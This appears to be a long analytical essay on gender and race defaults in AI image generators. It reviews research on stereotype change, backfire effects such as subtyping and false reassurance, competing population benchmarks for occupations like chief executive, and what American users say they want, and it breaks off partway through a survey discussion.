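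With a sample this small, the true gap in warmth after a month could be anywhere from 2 to 12 points. The sitcom had no detectable effect on how much time people would volunteer for an organisation defending Arabs' civil rights, or on whether they asked for information about such campaigns. In *Entertainment Education as a Means to Reduce Anti-Muslim Prejudice*, Siem, Neymeyer and Rohmann replicated a companion experiment, which used a music video, with 203 people in Germany. They didn't repeat the sitcom experiment, which is the one with the follow-up.

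If the result holds up, it is probably because viewers got to know the characters. In an average episode of *Little Mosque*, white and minority characters exchanged 206 lines, and viewers who identified more with the Muslim characters showed less bias a month later. That last finding is only a correlation, and less prejudiced people may find those characters easier to identify with. A picture of a nurse on a leaflet has no dialogue or plot, so the sitcom is only indirect evidence about an image default.

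### Ten years of women in charge

The longest exposure comes from politics in India, where some village councils must have a woman as chief. The requirement is assigned at random, so researchers can compare otherwise similar villages. *Powerful Women* (Beaman, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2009) found that after ten years of quotas, women were more likely to stand for and win council seats where the law had required a woman chief in the previous two elections. Villagers who had lived under a woman chief also rated women leaders as more effective and held weaker stereotypes about gender roles.

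Beaman and colleagues measured these attitudes partly with recorded speeches that differed only in whether a man or a woman was speaking. They also used an IAT that paired male and female leaders with good and bad. According to J-PAL, a research network that runs and summarises field trials, the quotas did not change villagers' taste for women leaders in the short run. Villagers did, however, come to think that women could do the job.

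This is much stronger evidence than any picture experiment, because the outcome was real elections and the exposure lasted years. But it is also the least like seeing a picture, because villagers could see what a chief did about their problems and so learned from her record as well as her sex. Some of the electoral gains may have come about because the women now had experience and contacts, or because others saw that standing for office was possible.

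### A lifetime of media

Advocates of a representational goal could reply that people see generated pictures repeatedly, not just once. Kay and colleagues based their long-term prediction on cultivation theory, which George Gerbner developed in the 1970s to explain the effects of such repeated exposure. A First Look, the companion site to a communication textbook, reports one of the theory's classic findings: heavy television viewers thought 5% of society worked in law enforcement, while light viewers said 1%.

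Television viewing is typically only weakly related to beliefs that match what television shows. Morgan and Shanahan's *Two Decades of Cultivation Research* combined 20 years of findings and found an average correlation of 0.09 between the two. Including later research gives a similar figure, about 0.11. Viewing would then account for only about 1% of the variation in these beliefs.

That number may be too low, because it compares heavy viewers with light ones and so misses any shift that television has caused in everybody. It may also be too high, because much of the research is correlational. Someone who lives in a dangerous neighbourhood, for example, may both fear crime and stay in to watch television. A First Look lists the lack of longitudinal studies as a main weakness of the theory. Cultivation research makes a small cumulative effect plausible, but a developer can't use it to estimate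 how large an effect a year of generated pictures would have.

### What repeated viewing could add up to

A simple model shows what we would need to know to predict how long the effects last. Suppose each viewing closes 7% of the gap between a person's estimate and what the pictures show, as in the experiment by Kay and colleagues. Before the next viewing, a fraction *f* of the shift from the person's original estimate fades.

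Let *s* be the share of the original gap that the viewer has closed so far. A viewing raises it to 0.93*s* + 0.07, and fading then reduces it to (1 − *f*) × (0.93*s* + 0.07). The estimate stops moving when each viewing adds exactly as much as fading takes away, which happens at

*s* = 0.07(1 − *f*) ÷ [1 − 0.93(1 − *f*)]

The table applies this to someone who starts by correctly estimating that 20% of software developers are women. It gives their estimate after a great many viewings, just before the next one.

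| Fades between viewings | Share of gap closed | Equal default (50% women) | Amplified default (2% women) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 2% |
| 1% | 87% | 46% | 4% |
| 10% | 39% | 32% | 13% |
| 50% | 7% | 22% | 19% |
| 90% | 1% | 20% | 20% |

If none of the shift fades, the person ends up believing whatever the model shows. If 10% fades each time, the choice between these two defaults makes a long-run difference of 19 percentage points to what the person believes, and if half fades, only 3. With fast fading, further viewings also soon stop mattering. When half the shift fades each time, three viewings take the person 90% of the way to the final level.

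How often someone uses the product also matters, because the effect fades more over longer gaps. At a loss of 10% a day, a person who sees developers under the equal default every day ends at 32%, while someone who sees them once a week ends at 22%. The same default could therefore affect a designer who makes pictures all day but have little effect on a casual user.

Nobody has measured how fast the effects of generated images fade, and the studies above give very different rates. The counter-stereotypic procedures that Lai et al. tested lost about nine-tenths of their effect in roughly two days, or about two-thirds a day if the rate is constant. A daily viewer who forgot that quickly would settle at about 21%. The sitcom lost 14% of its effect on warmth in about five weeks, or 0.4% a day, and a daily viewer who forgot at that rate would settle at about 48%. Neither study measured estimates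 of proportions, so perhaps neither rate applies. But 21% and 48% span almost the whole range from no lasting effect to complete belief in the picture.

The model also assumes that the hundredth set of pictures has as much effect as the first, although people may stop noticing them. If the 7% is only anchoring, all of it could disappear as soon as the person looks away, and the effect would not build up over repeated viewings. The starting point might also change. If generated pictures fill websites and advertisements, the rest of what a person sees will shift in the same direction, and less will pull the estimate back.

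### An experiment that would settle the rate

Sim and colleagues call for longitudinal studies of people who use image generators repeatedly. To measure how the effects fade, such a study would have to control what people see and how long they wait before answering.

For example, researchers could give volunteers an image generator for three months, along with a weekly job such as illustrating a careers leaflet. Each volunteer would make pictures of about 20 occupations. For each occupation, the researchers would randomly decide whether the model exaggerates the real gender imbalance, matches it, or shows equal numbers of women and men. They would also randomize how often the occupation comes up and whether the volunteer estimates its share of women an hour, a day, a week or a month after last seeing it. Volunteers would answer only once about each occupation after the pictures, so that they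 couldn't simply repeat themselves, and the researchers would mix the question with others about pay and training to make it less noticeable. Occupations that never appear in the pictures would serve as the comparison.

Comparing results across delays would show how quickly the effect fades, and comparing occupations seen once with those seen many times would show whether it accumulates. If the model is right and nothing fades, the tenth viewing should add about half as much as the first.

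Showing the same person images made under different defaults wouldn't work for a general stereotype, such as the link between men and brilliance, because every picture could affect it. Studying such a stereotype requires separate groups, each with one default throughout, and far more people. If the immediate effect on the IAT is 0.11 standard deviations and a third of it survives, each group would need nearly 12,000 people for an 80% chance of detecting the remaining effect. A company that already runs an image generator could recruit that many users far more easily than a university could.

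## When do counter-stereotypic images backfire?

Counter-stereotypic pictures backfire if they have the opposite of their intended effect or harm the people they were meant to help. People who see a picture of a woman engineer may dismiss her as an exception or conclude that discrimination is over, and girls may compare themselves with her and become discouraged. Someone who finds that the picture misrepresents a real workplace may also stop trusting its publisher. Most research on these risks used written descriptions, celebrities or elections, so applying it to generated pictures involves some guesswork.

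### Backfire in a simulated image generator

The studies by Sim and colleagues come much closer to real use, and they show little sign of backfire. If counter-stereotypic pictures strengthened the link between men and brilliance at all, the combined results suggest that the average increase was at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. That average could hide a bad reaction among men, but in Study 2 men scored nearly the same on the IAT after seeing counter-stereotypic pictures (0.15) as after seeing only objects (0.14).

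One result does look like backfire. Study 1 also measured benevolent sexism, the view that women are purer or more delicate than men and need men's protection, and Sim and colleagues report that men scored higher on it after seeing balanced pictures. The effect of the pictures differed between men and women (p = 0.042). In the balanced-picture group, men averaged 0.96 and women 0.44.

This is weak evidence. Sim and colleagues included the sexism questions only as an exploratory measure. They tested whether men and women reacted differently on six measures, and found a significant difference only on the sexism questions. Even if the pictures had no effect, six independent tests would have about a 26% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. A standard correction for six tests would require a p-value below about 0.008.

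The pattern is also odd, because pictures that completely reverse the stereotype should provoke men more than balanced ones do, yet the paper singles out the balanced ones. Study 2 measured sexism again but had no balanced pictures, so it couldn't check the result. Developers should test the effect before counting it against an equal default.

### Treating her as an exception

Subtyping usually just protects a stereotype, but it can also strengthen one. Suppose someone knows ten women and considers two technically minded. If he starts to see those two as a separate type, the share of technical people among the women he still sees as ordinary falls from 20% to zero.

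In classic experiments, Weber and Crocker (1983) gave people the same amount of stereotype-breaking information about a group such as lawyers, either concentrated in a few members or spread across many. People gradually adjusted their view of the group when many members each broke the stereotype a little, but tended to set aside the exceptions when a few members broke it dramatically. A further experiment suggested this was because dramatic exceptions seemed unrepresentative of the group.

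Later research mostly supports this. The third paper in the series *Cognitive models of stereotype change* reports two studies in which stereotypes again changed most when the exceptions were spread out. The change depended on how typical of the group the exceptions seemed in other ways. But the second paper compared two extreme exceptions with six milder ones and found some evidence that the extreme ones had more effect when the group seemed uniform. A later study, by contrast, found that spreading out the exceptions helped only when a group seemed uniform. It is therefore unclear which groups the rule applies to.

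People also need little excuse to treat someone who breaks a stereotype as an exception. In *Maintaining Stereotypes in the Face of Disconfirmation* (Kunda and Oleson, 1995), adding one neutral fact to the description of such a person was enough to let readers treat him or her as a special case. Kunda and Oleson (1997) found that moderate exceptions changed stereotypes more than extreme ones did.

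Martinez, Krasner and colleagues (2025), in *Social Group Discovery, Structure, and Stereotype Updating*, offer a mathematical explanation of why extremity matters. They assume that people work out who belongs together from how everyone behaves, using Bayes' rule:

probability of a grouping, given the behaviour ∝ probability of the behaviour, given the grouping × prior probability of the grouping

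The prior favours a small number of groups, so people start by assuming that everyone belongs together, but one person's behaviour can overturn that assumption. As a simplified example, suppose members of a group share the majority view on any political issue 95% of the time, while an outsider is equally likely to agree or disagree with it. Suppose also that an observer initially thinks a newcomer is ten times as likely to be a member as an outsider. If she disagrees with the majority on two issues out of eight, the odds are still nearly 5 to 1 that she belongs. If she disagrees on three, the odds are 4 to 1 that she doesn't, and the observer then learns little about the group from her views.

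Martinez and colleagues tested a fuller version of this model. Participants learned the political opinions of several strangers, one of whom disagreed with the rest to varying degrees, and then rated how similar the strangers were. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how many groups each participant perceived.

| Share of issues on which one stranger disagreed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
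|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups perceived (8 strangers, 8 issues) | 1.61 | 1.66 | 1.87 | 2.12 | 2.40 |
| Groups perceived (6 strangers, 12 issues) | 1.68 | 1.65 | 2.11 | 2.27 | 2.40 |

People began to see a separate group when the stranger disagreed on about half the issues. The model also predicts that a moderate dissenter will make people less sure what to expect of a new member, and that their confidence will return once they put the dissenter in a separate group. When people were asked directly how confident they were, only two of the seven experiments supported this prediction. Another measure supported it in most of the experiments, but it was chosen after the fact. So the evidence is good that people put extreme exceptions in a separate category, but weaker that the stereotype recovers as a result.

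An image model could produce either kind of exception. Thousands of different women engineers, each unusual only in her job, would resemble the spread-out exceptions that changed people's views of lawyers. If the model always drew the same striking young woman in front of a wall of equations, viewers could more easily dismiss her as atypical. Pictures also can't leave out details as a written description can. Every generated engineer has some kind of hair, clothes and office, and viewers could use any of these as a reason to dismiss her, though they may notice a background detail less than a sentence about it.

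The size of a batch may matter too. Using the earlier figure of 20.3% women among software developers, a batch of four pictures that includes any women would include only one about 69% of the time under a proportional default, compared with 27% under an equal default. A lone woman among three men may look more like an exception than one of two women would, which would slightly favour equal shares. This extrapolates from the subtyping research, whose experiments didn't test it.

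### Discouraging the people it should encourage

Pictures that encourage some girls, as in the chemistry experiment, could discourage others. For *My Fair Physicist?* (2012), Betz and Sekaquaptewa had 144 girls aged roughly 11 to 13 read interviews with three successful university women and see their photographs. Some of the women wore make-up and pink or pastel clothes and liked fashion magazines. Others dressed plainly and liked reading. Half the girls read about women who excelled in maths, engineering or biochemistry, and the other half read about women who were successful in general.

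Sparks (2012), in *Study: Feminizing STEM Role Models Turns Off Girls*, reports that the feminine scientists reduced the girls' interest in maths, confidence in their ability and expectations of success. In Scientific American's *The Trouble with Barbie Science*, Betz adds that girls who already disliked maths or science felt least likely to take maths classes after reading about these women. In a second experiment, with 42 girls, those uninterested in maths saw the feminine scientists' success as the least attainable. Betz's explanation is that being both very feminine and very good at science looks like two achievements, and a girl who doubts she can manage one may feel that she has no hope of managing both.

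Every girl in the main experiment read about women, some of them plainly dressed scientists, so the results are evidence against a particular way of showing women scientists. They don't show that girls would have done better with pictures of men. With about 36 girls in each group, a comparison of two groups could reliably detect only differences of around two-thirds of a standard deviation or more, so the true effect may be much smaller than the one observed.

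A broader review, *Which role models are effective for which students* (Gladstone and Cimpian, 2021), covers 55 articles on role models in science, technology, engineering and maths. Describing a role model as competent helped students up to a point, but exceptional competence often put them off. In Woodcock's *Implicit ingroup biases and performance under threat*, for example, women already studying these subjects identified less with maths after exposure to women role models with outstanding grades, although this appeared only on an implicit measure and not in self-reports. The risk therefore isn't limited to girls who dislike these subjects.

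Gladstone and Cimpian found that every case where a role model lowered motivation was linked in some way to success that seemed unattainable. This pattern is useful but not conclusive, because almost any disappointing role model can seem out of reach in hindsight. They also found that role models were more likely to backfire among girls and students from racial minorities, the students such role models are usually meant to encourage.

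Defaulting to stereotypic images has risks too. Gladstone and Cimpian found that white or male role models did not motivate students from underrepresented groups and sometimes discouraged them. Role models from underrepresented groups often had positive effects on all students, including white students and boys.

Two pupils from the same group can react differently to the same role model. *The Effect of Math Exemplars on Math Stereotypes* (Gao, Kuchynka and Rivera, 2025) tested how counter-stereotypic mathematicians affected Black and Latino middle-school pupils, and found that the effects varied with how much the pupils saw maths as part of who they were. A developer can't know how much the person typing a prompt sees maths that way.

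A picture of an engineer doesn't include exam results or a life story, so it may be less intimidating than the profiles in these experiments. It can still suggest that only a certain kind of woman becomes an engineer, especially if the model gives her the broad smile that Weinmann and colleagues noticed in pictures of women. Betz and Sekaquaptewa recommend showing women using equipment and doing research, which an image model can easily depict.

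A chatbot that invents a woman physicist for a school worksheet may make her the youngest professor in her university's history, or mention that she failed her first physics exam. Gladstone and Cimpian's review suggests that mentioning the failed exam would encourage students more.

### Making inequality look solved

A picture of a successful Black executive might convince white viewers that Black people can run companies, and also that nothing is stopping them. Critcher and Risen (2014) tested this in eight experiments in *If He Can Do It, So Can They*. People took what seemed to be a quiz on famous faces. Some saw a successful Black figure, such as Ken Frazier, then head of the drug company Merck, while others saw a white counterpart. Everyone then gave their views on race in America in what they thought was a separate study.

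People who were not Black became less inclined to believe that race still holds Black Americans back after seeing the Black figures, but not after seeing successful Black athletes. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *African American Success Stories Have a Downside*, the shift also occurred when researchers told people that the person was an exception, for example that Frazier was the only Black chief executive among the 75 largest companies. The people whose views changed were those who most firmly denied that one example could justify a change of mind.

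So a viewer can decide that Frazier is unlike most Black people, keep the stereotype, and still take his success as proof that others could have done the same. Critcher and Risen suggest that one success shows what is possible, even if it isn't typical. Reducing the number of counter-examples may therefore not remove the risk. If a single executive is enough, a proportional default could reassure people too.

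Other experiments found the opposite effect. *Effects of atypical exemplars on racial beliefs* (Bodenhausen, 1995) reports three experiments testing the claim that white audiences take images of affluent Black Americans as evidence that no barriers remain. White participants saw more discrimination in society after thinking of a successful and well-liked Black person. Thinking of a successful Black person they felt neutral about made no difference, and the effect of a well-liked person disappeared if participants first thought about how unusual that person was. Bodenhausen's explanation is that liking one member of a group makes people more sympathetic to the rest.

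The results conflict most clearly when viewers know that the person is atypical. That knowledge removed the effect in Bodenhausen's experiments, but the effect remained in Critcher and Risen's. Both sets of experiments mainly used real, famous people, whose careers are at least evidence of what someone has achieved. Nobody knows or particularly likes the executive in a generated picture, so Bodenhausen's account predicts little effect in either direction. Critcher and Risen's account is less clear about invented people. An invented executive is not evidence of what is possible, but participants in their experiments drew such conclusions without realizing it, and viewers might not consider whether the person exists.

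### Before and after Obama

Barack Obama's election was a much larger counter-stereotypic example. In *The ironic consequences of Obama's election*, Kaiser, Drury and colleagues (2009) surveyed 74 students at the University of Washington in the ten days before the result and again in the week after. The students answered on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Belief | Before | After | Cohen's d |
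|---|---|---|---|
| America has made great progress towards racial equality | 5.41 | 5.78 | 0.46 |
| Anyone who works hard can succeed | 3.59 | 3.77 | 0.16 |
| America still needs further progress on race | 5.31 | 4.65 | −0.61 |
| Policies against racial inequality deserve support | 4.50 | 4.25 | −0.22 |

About four in five of the students supported Obama, so hostility to him can't explain the change. National polls moved in the same direction. The share of Americans who called discrimination against Black people a serious problem fell from 63% in January 2008 to 54% just after the election.

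The survey doesn't show that respondents were mistaken. One of the three questions about progress asked whether the 2008 election showed strides towards equality, and someone could reasonably agree with that more after Obama won. The survey also had no comparison group, so other events that fortnight could have affected the answers.

The drop in support for policies would be the most worrying result, but it was small, and Kaiser and colleagues could not explain it. Students who came to see more progress, or to believe more in hard work, were no more likely to withdraw their support. The study's most direct test therefore did not support the theory that false reassurance makes people abandon remedies, though 74 students are too few to rule it out.

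Obama's effect on prejudice is a separate question, because someone can like Black people more and still think discrimination is over. An early paper, *The Obama effect*, reported much lower implicit prejudice and stereotyping among non-Black students than earlier studies had found at the same universities. It involved about 300 students in Wisconsin and Florida, according to UW–Madison. Because it compared them with earlier groups, differences between the groups could account for some of the drop.

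Studies with far larger samples found almost no change in racial attitudes during Obama's campaign and presidency. *Implicit (and explicit) racial attitudes barely changed during Barack Obama's presidential campaign* (Schmidt and Nosek, 2010) used data from 479,405 people, collected over two and a half years. *Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Toward African Americans and Barack Obama* (Schmidt and Axt, 2016) covered the first seven years of his presidency and more than 2.2 million people, and also found no substantive change.

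An analysis of 1.3 million visitors to Harvard's IAT website, reported by PsyPost, found a somewhat different pattern. Implicit bias in favour of white people rose early in Obama's presidency and began to fall after the Black Lives Matter movement started in 2013. Tiny shifts are easy to detect in samples this large, so these studies may be describing the same small changes in different terms. Either way, years of exposure to the most prominent Black person in the world didn't noticeably reduce prejudice or produce a large backlash in these measures. Pictures of invented people are unlikely to do much more, unless viewers see them far more often or in settings where they have few other impressions to draw on.

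### Losing trust in the picture

A picture can also backfire when viewers find out that it is misleading. Suppose one in ten engineers at a company is a woman, but to attract more women, its careers page shows generated engineers, half of whom are women. A woman who joins because of that page will notice the difference on her first day. She may then doubt what the company told her about pay and promotion, and feel that it used women like her as decoration.

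The experiments above didn't test this, because their participants never got to compare the pictures with a real organisation. But the argument requires only that a viewer takes the picture as a description of a particular place and later learns that it is wrong, whether or not the picture changes any stereotypes.

False reassurance, by contrast, depends on viewers not learning that the picture is misleading. An investor who sees the careers page but never visits the office may conclude that the company treats women fairly, while the women who work there know that it doesn't. The same picture could therefore reassure outsiders and alienate insiders, and a survey that averaged their reactions might show no effect.

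People may also partly blame the model. They were angry at Google over Gemini's pictures of German soldiers because users had asked for a historical scene and hadn't chosen the people in it. On the careers page, the company chose the pictures and presented them as its staff. A more accurate default would make that mistake less likely, but a national average can still be wrong for a particular office.

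### What makes backfire more likely

Two of these lines of research seem to conflict on how images should depict a woman engineer. *Enhancing the Impact of Counterstereotypic Information* found in three experiments that stereotypes change more when the exception seems otherwise typical of her group. That suggests making the engineer look conventionally feminine, but that look is what put the schoolgirls off.

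The conflict is smaller than it appears, because women can look ordinary without looking glamorous. The plainly dressed scientists in Betz and Sekaquaptewa's experiment probably looked more like most women the girls knew than the ones in pink did. If a model showed women engineers of many ages, builds and styles doing routine work, viewers would find it harder to dismiss them as a special type, and more girls could see someone like themselves. Changing the share of women won't automatically produce this variety, particularly as strong guidance makes a model's pictures more alike.

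Discouragement matters more when viewers compare themselves with the person shown. A pupil choosing her school subjects is likely to do this, but a manager looking for a picture to fill a slide is not. A picture of an impressive woman scientist might therefore suit the manager's presentation but be a poor choice for a careers leaflet, even though the manager and the leaflet's designer could type the same prompt.

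False reassurance and distrust depend more on what viewers think the picture documents. A realistic group photograph captioned "our team" is presented as a record of specific people, so it is likely to mislead someone if its mix of people differs from the real team's, whichever default produced it. A cartoon engineer on a safety poster isn't presented as evidence of who works in engineering.

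## What would an accurate depiction be?

A proportional default has to match some group of real people, and "the world as it is" doesn't specify which. A developer has to pick a country and a year, define the job, and decide whether to count everyone in it or only newcomers. For chief executives, these choices can change the correct share of women nearly fivefold.

### Which chief executives?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employed people by occupation, race, Hispanic or Latino ethnicity, and sex* gives the official US figures, which cover 1.8 million chief executives in 2025. SHRM, an association of personnel managers, gives the equivalent figure for 2003. Fortune (2026) counts the women who run the 500 American companies with the highest revenue, and *A record 34 women now run Fortune Global 500 companies* (Hinchliffe, 2026) counts those who run the 500 largest in the world. *CEO Departures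 Are Rising, Even at Strong-Performing Companies* covers the Russell 3000, an index of American listed companies.

Two more sources cover people who became chief executives in 2025. The Official Board's *US CEO turnover accelerates and organizations adapt* summarises American figures from the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, and People Matters reports worldwide figures from another recruitment firm, Russell Reynolds.

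| Reference population | Women among 100 pictured chief executives |
|---|---|
| All US chief executives, 2025 | 33 |
| All US chief executives, 2003 | 23 |
| Fortune 500, 2026 | 11 |
| New appointments, US, 2025 | 9 |
| New appointments, worldwide, 2025 | 8 |
| Russell 3000, 2025 | 8 |
| Fortune Global 500, 2026 | 7 |

The gap between 33 and 11 is probably due mainly to size, since nearly all of the 1.8 million chief executives run something much smaller than a Fortune 500 company. Even the number of chief executives is uncertain. An earlier edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers counts only 211,230. That survey leaves out the self-employed, but this can't fully explain the difference, because the Bureau's *Employed full time* (2025) shows that the household survey already found more than a million full-time salaried chief executives in 2000. Perhaps many people call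 themselves chief executives when their employers would give them a different title.

Researchers have used both ends of this range. Richter and colleagues treat women's share of Fortune 500 CEOs, roughly 10%, as the statistical truth about CEOs, while Gupta and Brown use 31%, the general labour figure for 2023. A model that depicted 20% of chief executives as women would show about twice as many women as the first benchmark and about a third fewer than the second.

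Someone who wants pictures to reflect where a profession is heading might prefer to count only newcomers. For chief executives, this would lower the proportion of women depicted, because women's share of new appointments in 2025 was below their share of Fortune 500 chief executives. It would also make the default unstable, because there are only a couple of hundred appointments a year. Women's share of new appointments worldwide fell from 15% to about 8% in one year, a difference of roughly a dozen people.

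### Which scientist?

The definition of a job can matter even more than the choice of country or year. When Gupta and Brown looked for a benchmark for "cleaner", they found that women were about 29% of janitors and building cleaners but 89% of maids and housekeepers. They used a weighted average of 46%, which describes neither job. Their figure for "scientist" was 48%, but women are about 20% of physicists, 50% of biologists and 75% of psychologists.

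This is harder with pictures, because each one has to show a particular kind of scientist. Suppose a model draws every scientist in front of a physicist's blackboard and makes 48% of them women. That share matches the figure for scientists but is more than double the figure for physicists. To depict "a scientist" accurately, the model would need the right mix of fields and the right mix of people within each field.

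A picture also has to show traits other than sex. Among American software developers, 20.3% are women and 39.8% are Asian, more than five times the Asian share of all workers. The Bureau's table doesn't give the share who are Asian women, so a model could match both figures whether it made all 20 women in 100 pictures Asian or none of them. For jobs with fewer than about 50,000 workers, such as funeral home manager, the table gives no percentages.

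### One picture cannot be proportional

Even when people agree on the right figure, no single picture can match it. Women make up 20% of software developers, but a picture of one developer shows either 0% or 100% women. A model that depicts women 20% of the time can be working correctly and still produce no women in roughly 40% of four-picture batches.

Accuracy in this sense is a property of many pictures taken together. Estimating the share of women in a model's pictures to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 250 pictures. A developer or an auditor can generate that many, but a user who wants one picture for a slide won't.

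Judging pictures one at a time can push a model away from the right proportions. Suppose 80% of real software developers are men, and a company rewards its model whenever the person it draws has the same sex as a randomly chosen developer. A model that always draws a man will match 80% of the time, while one that draws women 20% of the time will match only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), so the reward favors never drawing a woman.

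Developers could make all-male batches less common by planning whole batches. If four out of every five batches contained exactly one woman among four pictures, and the fifth contained none, women would still be 20% of the total, but all-male batches would fall from about 40% to 20%. However, every woman would be the only one in her batch, which may encourage subtyping.

### Patients of the wrong sex

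A single picture can be wrong when the group it shows makes up almost none of the real cases. Eclampsia is a complication of pregnancy that causes seizures, so even one picture of a man with eclampsia misinforms the viewer.

In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients* (2025), Wiegand, Jung and colleagues asked Adobe Firefly, Microsoft's Bing Image Generator, Meta's Imagine and Midjourney for photographs of the face of a patient with each of 29 diseases. They collected 9,060 pictures in 2024, and two researchers judged the sex, age, weight and race of each patient shown. Adobe and Meta produced pictures of men with eclampsia and women with prostate cancer. Fourteen of the diseases mainly affect people of a particular age, sex or origin. Midjourney usually got that characteristic right for nine of them, and Adobe for two.

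These errors don't show up in the averages, because across all the diseases 49% of Adobe's patients and 48% of Meta's were male, close to the 52% in real patient data. Wiegand and colleagues suspect that measures to correct bias caused the errors. If so, the developers had applied something like an equal split between men and women by default, even to diseases that occur only in men or only in women.

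Accuracy matters in practice because people use generated images of patients in lectures, reading material and scientific papers, and to train other programs, including some that diagnose disease from faces. A student might get the wrong idea of what patients with a disease look like. Wiegand and colleagues measured only the images, so how often they mislead anyone is unknown.

The results for race also depend on the reference population. White people made up 87% of the patients in Adobe's images, 78% in Midjourney's, 68% in Bing's and 28% in Meta's, compared with 20% in the pooled patient data. But those data come largely from worldwide sources, so a leaflet for a hospital in Munich would need a different figure.

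They also had to set a tolerance, and they counted a model's depiction of sex as accurate if the ratio of women to men was within a factor of 1.5 of the real ratio. For chief executives, a model would pass with about 25% to 42% women if the benchmark is the whole US workforce, and with about 8% to 16% if it is the Fortune 500. These ranges don't overlap, so no model could pass both tests.

### What a true share of thieves doesn't tell anyone

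Richter and colleagues included "thief" and "terrorist" among the categories they studied. For roles like these, pictures that show each group in its true proportion can still mislead, because viewers may confuse the share of thieves who belong to a group with the share of the group who are thieves.

Take an invented town of one million adults, of whom 100,000 belong to a minority. It has 1,000 thieves, and 300 of them belong to the minority. A proportional default would show the minority in 30% of pictures of thieves, three times its share of the population. The share of the minority who steal is

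0.30 × 0.001 ÷ 0.10 = 0.003

or 0.3%. The figure for everyone else is about 0.08%, so the pictures do reflect a real difference in rates. But 99.7% of the minority are not thieves, and a viewer who comes away feeling that a member of the minority is quite likely to be one has made an enormous mistake.

People can make the same mistake about software developers, but few suffer if a stranger overestimates their chance of writing code. Someone mistaken for a thief can lose a job or a flat.

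A model can also answer every prompt accurately and still produce an inaccurate collection of pictures, because prompts aren't a random sample of life. Suppose one in ten of the people it draws for users in this town is a thief, perhaps because crime stories need illustrations, and the rest are in ordinary roles, where the minority appears at its true 10%. Out of 1,000 pictures, 100 show thieves, 30 of them from the minority, and 900 show other people, 90 of them from the minority. A quarter of the minority people in the pictures are then thieves, compared with 8% of the majority.

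Finding the true share may be impossible. Police records describe the people who were caught, and who gets caught depends partly on whom the police were watching. Governments also disagree about who counts as a terrorist.

### Average, ideal and normal

People's idea of what is normal isn't purely descriptive, which matters if a developer tries to avoid statistics by asking for a "normal" or "typical" engineer. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked one group how many hours of television the average person watches in a day, another how many would be ideal, and a third how many are normal. The answers averaged 4.0, 2.3 and 3.0. For 14 of 20 such topics, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal.

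Typical examples show the same mixture. Bear and Knobe had people rate short descriptions of teachers, grandmothers, dogs and other things. The descriptions they judged to be the best examples of a category were both more average and closer to the ideal. For instance, they rated a sweet grandmother who knits and tells stories as more prototypical than the grandmother they rated most average, who loves her grandchildren but sometimes gets grumpy.

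In one of their experiments, people saw 100 drawings of an invented hunting tool, each with a grade for how well it worked, and then adjusted a drawing until it looked like a normal one. Both the average length and the length that worked best influenced the result. When other people had to draw an average tool instead, the length that worked best didn't influence their answers.

It is tempting to conclude that people would find pictures of software developers normal if the share of women were somewhere between 20% and whatever they consider ideal. The evidence for that is thin. Only three of the 20 topics concerned the share of a population, and the results varied widely:

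| Share of students | Average | Ideal | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheat on an exam | 34.6% | 3.5% | 16.0% |
| Drop out of high school | 12.6% | 3.8% | 11.1% |
| Suffer bullying in middle school | 27.6% | 2.3% | 27.3% |

For cheating, the normal share was more than halfway from the average to the ideal, but for bullying it was almost the same as the average. "Ideal" also doesn't have to mean equality. If someone's ideal engineer is a brilliant, obsessive man, adding the ideal to the average makes the typical engineer more stereotypical.

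If a developer measures accuracy by asking people whether its pictures look normal, or like good examples of an engineer, the answers will mix facts with preferences. The developer can't tell from the answers alone how much of each they contain.

### Does a picture claim anything?

Calling a default inaccurate assumes that the pictures make some claim about the world. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt et al., 2021) distinguishes truthful AI systems, which state only what is true, from honest ones, which state only what they believe. A system with false beliefs can therefore be honest without being truthful.

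Richter and colleagues extend this to images. They call an output truthful if it matches the facts and honest if it faithfully reflects what the model learned from its training data. If a model showed 10% women among engineers because its training captions did, its output would be honest but untruthful. A developer who raised the share to the official figure would make the output more truthful but less honest.

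The extension to images is weaker than it looks, because Evans and colleagues wrote about systems that make statements in words, and it is unclear what claim a picture of a software developer would express. It can't be that the person shown exists, because she doesn't, or that 20% of developers are women, because one picture can't express a percentage. At most, the picture conveys that a developer could look like this, which is true of a woman and of a man. Honesty is no easier to apply, because it depends on beliefs. Evans and colleagues doubted that the models of 2021 had any, and frequencies in training data are not obviously beliefs.

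Under a strict reading of Evans and colleagues' definition, a system that makes no statements is trivially truthful, so neither an equal default nor an amplified one is a lie. But they also describe a broader kind of truthfulness, which includes not using true statements to mislead. That comes closer to the problem with pictures, because viewers adjust their estimates after seeing them even if no one has claimed anything.

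The words around a picture can turn it into a claim. If a user asks what the people in a typical software team look like, a picture given in reply can be wrong, because it answers a factual question. A request for "a software developer" is a request for an illustration. A request for a named historical scene is closer to a factual question, because the picture can be checked against records.

Evans and colleagues suggest asking a system follow-up questions to find out whether an earlier statement was misleading. The same check would work for a chatbot that makes pictures. A user could ask whether the four developers it has just drawn reflect the real share of women, and the reply would be either true or false. A chatbot that draws equal numbers of women and men by default could pass by replying that the real share in the United States is about 20%. But someone who sees the same pictures in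 a leaflet can't ask the chatbot about them.

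## What do users want to be shown?

American users mostly want pictures of people at work to look realistic, and very few want a default that reverses the real proportions. Support for showing equal numbers of men and women was 5% in one survey and 32% in another, and much of that gap probably comes from how the researchers asked the question.

### Choosing among eleven pictures

Richter and colleagues first asked 719 Americans, a sample representative by age, sex and ethnicity, 15 questions such as how many out of 10 firefighters are men. Six questions were about the share of men or women in a role, and the other nine were decoys. Each participant then saw 11 AI-generated pictures for one of the six roles. Each picture showed ten people, from zero to ten of them women, and participants said which mix they found appropriate.

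On average, people wanted the pictures to show roughly what they believed to be true. For firefighters, thieves and "kindergartners" (evidently kindergarten teachers), the average mix they wanted didn't differ significantly from the average they had estimated. For chief executives, nurses and terrorists, they wanted a somewhat more even mix than they had estimated. For example, they estimated that about 20% of chief executives were women, and wanted about 34% of those in the pictures to be women.

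Individual answers varied much more. The table shows the percentage of participants who gave each kind of answer, excluding the 3% to 13% who didn't think the role had its usual majority.

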